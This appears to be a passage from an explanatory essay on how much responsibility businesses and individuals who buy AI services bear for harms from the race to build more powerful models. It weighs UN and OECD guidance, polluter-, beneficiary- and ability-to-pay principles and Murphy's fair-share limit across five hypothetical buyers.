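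Buyers might still avoid responsibility because the guide covers harms connected with a company's own operations, products or services, not everything its suppliers do. A hospital that uses today's model to summarise patient records is connected with how the lab made that model, but much less clearly with the lab's rush to build the next one. A campaigner could reply that the lab uses the same researchers and revenue for both, but the guide doesn't settle the point.

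The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) deals with companies and governments that buy AI without developing it. It concentrates on systems built for specific tasks and on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and doesn't directly cover the development of AI. A company could therefore follow this guidance carefully without asking what its payments fund.

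The voluntary standards of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, use the same three kinds of involvement. Its general standards add that a contribution must be substantial, not minor or trivial, so neither a subscriber who pays $20 a month nor most businesses would count as contributors. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) covers more of the industry than the UN report, from investors and chip makers to developers and companies in any sector that only use AI. Most of its examples concern developers, but under the guidance, companies that use AI should also look for harms in their business relationships.

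The UN guide also rejects the idea behind offsetting a subscription with a donation. It states that there is "no equivalent of a carbon off-set" for harm to human rights, so a company can't make up for abuses in one place by doing good in another. A donation that reduced the same risk the payment had created would be easier to defend, but only if the donor could show that it had worked.

### Who gains and who can afford it

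Governments face a similar problem when they divide the costs of climate change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* describes three principles they might follow. One of them, the polluter-pays principle, charges those who caused the emissions. Critics object that few people knew about the danger before 1990. Defenders reply that someone can owe money for a harm without being to blame for it.

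Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained pay. Suppose a hospital and a law firm each pay a lab $1 million. The hospital saves $1.2 million of staff time, for a net gain of $200,000, while the law firm wins work that brings it a net gain of $1.8 million. If they split a $100,000 safety bill in proportion to spending, each would pay $50,000. If they split it in proportion to net gains, the hospital would pay $10,000 and the law firm $90,000.

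Sharing responsibility by benefit seems fairer, but people often can't control whether they benefit. Patients gain from a hospital's software without choosing it, and a company may gain because a rival's AI project failed. Measuring a buyer's benefit also requires estimating what would have happened without the purchase, and a buyer who expects a bill will make the benefit look as small as possible.

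The ability-to-pay principle charges whoever can most easily afford to pay. If the hospital breaks even and the law firm makes $20 million a year, the law firm pays the whole $100,000. Critics say this assigns responsibility poorly, because having money doesn't connect anyone with the problem. A profitable brewery that has never bought AI would owe more than a struggling start-up that sells only AI. The objection is weaker if the aim is only to fund safety work, because governments already fund fire brigades by taxing people who have never started a fire.

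### When other buyers do nothing

Each of these principles gives a buyer a share of the cost, but other buyers may refuse to pay theirs. The philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the duty to help others is a joint project, in which nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. On this view, buyers who are willing to pay don't owe more because others refuse.

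Suppose ten equal customers ought to fund a $100 million testing centre, so each owes $10 million, and four of them refuse. Under Murphy's limit, the other six still owe $10 million each, and the centre is $40 million short. If the six had to make up the difference, each would owe about $16.7 million. It does seem unfair for them to pay an extra $6.7 million each because the others refused.

The main reply to Murphy is an example about a rescue. Two children are drowning and two adults are standing on the bank, so each adult's fair share is to save one child. If one adult walks away, the other surely can't save one child and leave the second to drown. According to Young, Goodin took this side, holding that people may have to make up for others' failure to do their part.

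The reply is convincing when the extra burden is small and the stakes are high. It is weaker when the same people keep refusing, because the willing customers would then have to take on their share indefinitely. Murphy's limit also applies only to sacrifice, not to easy steps. If a government department can secure a safety test by adding a clause to its contract, other departments' failure to do the same is no reason for it to stop.

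Murphy's view depends on a separate rule for what counts as a fair share. Spending could be that rule, and this may be one of its better uses, because a willing buyer would know in advance the most that others could ask of it. But Murphy was writing about the duty to help people in need, and a buyer who has made the danger worse may owe more than a bystander's fair share.

### Five buyers compared

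Imagine a lab with revenue of $10 billion a year and five users, all of whom have read warnings about the race:

- A hospital pays $1 million for models that summarise patient records. It comes out $500,000 ahead and breaks even overall.
- A software reseller pays $1 million for models that it builds into a coding tool. The tool makes a profit of $2 million, which is the company's only profit.
- A phone maker pays $100 million and has threatened to leave unless the lab releases its next model three months early. It comes out $20 million ahead and makes $5 billion a year.
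- A children's charity pays $10,000 and comes out $5,000 ahead, with no money to spare. It is so well known that newspapers would report its departure.
- A student uses the free version all day and would pay $500 a year for it if necessary.

| | Hospital | Reseller | Phone maker | Charity | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending share | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Duty to press for change (Young) | Moderate, mainly with other hospitals | Moderate, since it chooses models for its users | Heavy | Heavy for its size | Light, mainly through student groups |
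| Blame (Lepora and Goodin) | Low | Low, but higher if it wants faster releases | High | Very low | Almost none |
| Involvement (UN) | Linked at most | Linked at most | Contributes | Linked at most | Not covered, as not a business |
| Leverage | Little alone | Some | A lot | Some, through publicity | Almost none alone |
| Gain | $500,000 | $2 million | $20 million | $5,000 | $500 |
| Money to spare each year | None | $2 million | $5 billion | None | None |

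Murphy's limit would apply to all five, so it doesn't help to rank them.

Every measure puts the phone maker first, but for different reasons. If it had threatened to leave unless the lab spent three more months on safety tests, its spending share would still be 1%, and its gain and profit would be the same. But it would be much less to blame, and it would be using its leverage as the UN recommends. The spending-share rule doesn't distinguish between a customer who pushes a lab to hurry and one who pushes it to be careful.

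The hospital and the reseller have equal spending shares, but the reseller gains four times as much, and only the reseller has money to spare. It can also move all its users to another lab by changing a default setting, while the hospital controls only its own purchases.

The charity pays a hundredth of what the hospital does but probably has more influence on at least one occasion. It can't threaten to leave once it has left, so it may achieve more by asking the lab for something first. The student pays nothing, benefits a little and could join a campaign, but might also cost the lab money.

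### How well spending stands in for the rest

Spending has one advantage over all the other measures because companies already record it. Nobody keeps accounts of leverage, and a company may discover how much it had only after using it. The phone maker could insist that it had only expressed a preference about release dates. It would have a strong reason to do so, since the UN expects a company to help repair harms it contributed to but not harms it was merely linked to. The phone maker could hardly deny having paid $100 million, because the payment is in two companies' books, though its exact share is easier to dispute.

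Defenders can add that big spenders usually have more influence and gain more. The five users provide a rough test. Spending ranks one user above the other in nine of the ten possible pairs, all except the hospital and the reseller. Ranking by gain gives the same order in all nine. Ranking by leverage agrees in seven, and the two exceptions arise because the charity spends less than the hospital and the reseller but has more leverage than either. Ranking by money to spare agrees in six and ties in the other three.

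The result is respectable, especially since two of the five cases were chosen to expose the rule's weaknesses. The rule is also meant to measure how much more responsible one buyer is than another, but it does this badly. The phone maker spends 100 times as much as the reseller but gains only 10 times as much, and has 2,500 times as much money to spare.

One reason to expect gains to follow spending is that buyers rarely pay more for something than they expect it to be worth. Spending is therefore a rough minimum for the total value a buyer expects to get. It is a poor measure of how much value is left after paying, and it doesn't indicate the value of a subscription that someone has forgotten to cancel.

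Spending is less reliably linked to power. As groups, Anthropic's five largest customers and its roughly 40 million small ones have nearly equal spending shares, at about a quarter each. The five companies could quickly agree on a demand that Anthropic would have to take seriously. The 40 million would find it much harder to coordinate, although the boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 showed that some small customers can act together when they are angry enough.

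Spending might be most useful for deciding whom to question first. A regulator or campaign group could ask each of Anthropic's roughly 250 largest customers what it had requested from the lab and whether it had pressed for speed or for safety. This would quickly identify the phone maker but miss the charity, which would have to come forward on its own.
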